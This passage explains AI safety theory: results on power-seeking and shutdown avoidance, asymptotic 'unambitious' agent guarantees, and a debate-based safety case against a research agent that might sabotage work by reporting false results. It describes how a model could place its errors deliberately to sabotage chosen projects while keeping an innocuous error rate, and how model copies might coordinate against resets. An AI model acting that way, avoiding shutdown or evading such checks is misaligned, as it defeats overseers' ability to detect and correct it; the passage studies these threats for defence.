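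*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the requirement of optimality, noting that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. It instead required retargetability, which roughly means that changing the agent's goal can change which outcome it chooses. Suppose a robot picks the best of the four outcomes 60% of the time and otherwise picks one at random. Averaged over the 24 possible rankings of the outcomes, it still stays on 75% of the time. A robot that always shuts down, whatever its goal, is not retargetable, so the result does not apply to it.

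Whether a training procedure is retargetable can depend on its budget. If a robot's softmax policy starts out almost certain to choose shutdown, and gives each other outcome a probability of $10^{-12}$, it will still choose shutdown after a million policy-gradient steps, wherever the highest reward lies. With unlimited training and exact gradients, it would end up choosing the outcome with the highest reward. The procedure would therefore tend to produce robots that stay on if training continued to the limit, but not if it stopped after a million steps.

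The 75% also depends on counting every order of the rewards equally, but neither developers' choice of rewards nor the goals that training produces are random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) addressed part of this problem. They considered only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and assumed that the agent had learned one of them. Under further simplifying assumptions, they showed that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result doesn't require the agent's goal to match its reward function, but it does require a goal consistent with all the rewards the agent received in training. An agent whose training stopped early, or that acts from loosely connected habits, may not have such a goal.

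### Guarantees that apply eventually

Researchers also use results about the limit of training to argue that a system will be safe. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) review the arguments that agents like AIXI would seek unlimited power, and propose an agent that would not. Like Mentee, described earlier, it learns from a human mentor and relies on the mentor less and less. Under a stated assumption, it eventually learns that interfering with the outside world does not affect its reward, and from then on it has no incentive to interfere.

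*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) proves a similar result about performance. With probability one, the agent's expected reward in an episode falls short of the human's by at least a given margin only finitely often, which still allows a billion bad episodes. That may be tolerable if a bad episode only means less reward, but if one episode can do irreversible harm, a safety property has to hold from the start. A safety guarantee of this kind would therefore need a bound on when the property begins to hold, or a separate reason why the agent is harmless until then.

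The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives asymptotic guarantees a more limited role in its 2025 research agenda. It defines them as proofs that a system will meet some specification if its training has enough resources, such as time, network capacity and good human data. The institute thinks that tests on today's models may not be strong enough evidence about more capable ones, and that fully verifying those more capable models mathematically may be too hard. It therefore wants to combine each proof with evidence that the actual training run converged and with tests of the model's behaviour, but it says the field is far from being able to do this.

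### A safety case based on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what such an argument would have to contain. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for thinking a system will be safe where its developers plan to use it. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human work, and returns a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

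The company trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about a question, a judge decides which is right, and the decision determines their rewards. This is meant to let people judge work they could not check unaided. In the version Buhl and colleagues consider, one system supports its answer with a series of smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true.

The safety case makes four claims:

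1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the share of mistakes below a slightly larger limit, $\varepsilon$.
4. A system with an error share of $\varepsilon$ cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

At an equilibrium, neither debater could earn more by changing its policy while the other's stayed the same. To support the first claim, the company would show that further training brings diminishing returns, which suggests a local equilibrium, and then argue that this equilibrium is also approximately global, which is much harder. Buhl and colleagues cite a proof that an algorithm can efficiently solve certain two-player games when a table can list all the options, but debate in natural language isn't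 such a game. They say they have no good evidence that gradient descent will avoid getting stuck at a poor local solution. A model may also fail to explore well-rewarded behaviour, and they describe the lack of any guarantee against this as a major gap.

A flat training curve would therefore only weakly support the first claim, as it did for the shop's system. UK AISI notes that learning theory can be used to show when training comes close to an optimum, but only in fully convex settings, which exclude neural networks. The institute hopes that theories closer to neural networks will help.

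The second claim rests on comparing debate with an ideal but impractical process in which judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. A single debate follows only one path through this tree of arguments, but if both debaters are good enough, the result should show who would have won the full version, much as one game of Go gives evidence about which player is stronger. With unlimited computing power, debaters could in theory settle a very large class of problems in front of a judge of limited speed. Real debaters, however, might produce an argument with a flaw that neither side can find in reasonable time. The judges also have to be right often enough, and small changes in the estimated probabilities must not reverse the final answer.

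The last two conditions may fail. A commenter on the institute's agenda doubted that any human error is unsystematic once it is described in enough detail. The institute assumes that judges are wrong on some unknown share of questions and is looking for a form of debate that reports uncertainty when those errors could change the answer. In experiments so far, debate has helped judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but the benefit has not carried over to debates where the debaters had little or no extra information.

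An approximate equilibrium is also useful only if the penalty for dishonesty is large enough to keep dishonest answers rare. If each dishonest answer lowers the debater's reward by at least 1 unit, an average shortfall of 0.01 in reward limits dishonest answers to 1%. If each one lowers it by only 0.05, the share could be 20%.

### The regret bound and its floor

The company keeps training the agent while it is in use, because its new tasks may differ from those in training. Suppose a single decision can cost at most $\rho$, the company retrains the agent every $k$ decisions, and the agent makes $T$ decisions in total. If the training objective were perfect, the agent's regret compared with an aligned system would be at most of order

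$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

The average loss per decision then falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$. Unlike a bare asymptotic guarantee, this bound states a rate, though it omits a constant factor. Buhl and colleagues add a second term for an imperfect objective, which gives $\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T$. With $\rho = 1$, $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon' = 1\%$, and ignoring constants, the two terms are as follows:

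| Decisions | $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ | $\rho\varepsilon' T$ | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.011 |

As the number of decisions grows, the average falls only towards 0.01, the error share multiplied by the damage from one error, and the total keeps growing. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the argument to settings where a single decision can do little damage. If one bad decision could cause a catastrophe, $\rho$ would be so large that the bound would offer no reassurance.

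### A hundred errors in 10,000 outputs

A model with a 1% error rate makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs. UK AISI points out that standard learning theory treats such errors as randomly distributed, whereas a sufficiently advanced model might choose where to make them.

Suppose the 10,000 outputs belong to 100 research projects with 100 outputs each, and sabotaging a project takes 10 bad outputs. If a model has an independent 1% chance of getting each output wrong, a typical project contains about one error, and the chance that any of the 100 projects contains 10 or more is about 1 in 130,000. A model that chose where to put its 100 errors could sabotage 10 projects. Both models have the same error rate, so measuring it would not distinguish them.

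A few outputs may also matter much more than the rest. If 100 of the 10,000 are critical to safety, random errors would affect one of them on average, but a model that erred selectively could get all 100 wrong.

Buhl and colleagues treat every remaining error as if a competent adversary had chosen it, then argue that sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can manage before the company resets it. This argument requires the limit on errors to apply within each project, because an average of 1% over all 10,000 outputs would allow one project to consist entirely of errors. Frequent retraining should make it harder to concentrate errors in this way, provided that the debates catch them. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from building up a plan across projects, although Buhl and colleagues note that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

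They also propose checking each finished paper in several separate debates and using it only if it passes all of them. How much this helps also depends on whether the debates' errors are independent. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of missing a false claim, all five debates would miss it only once in 100,000 cases. But if the claim exploited a bias that all the judges shared, five debates might be no better than one.
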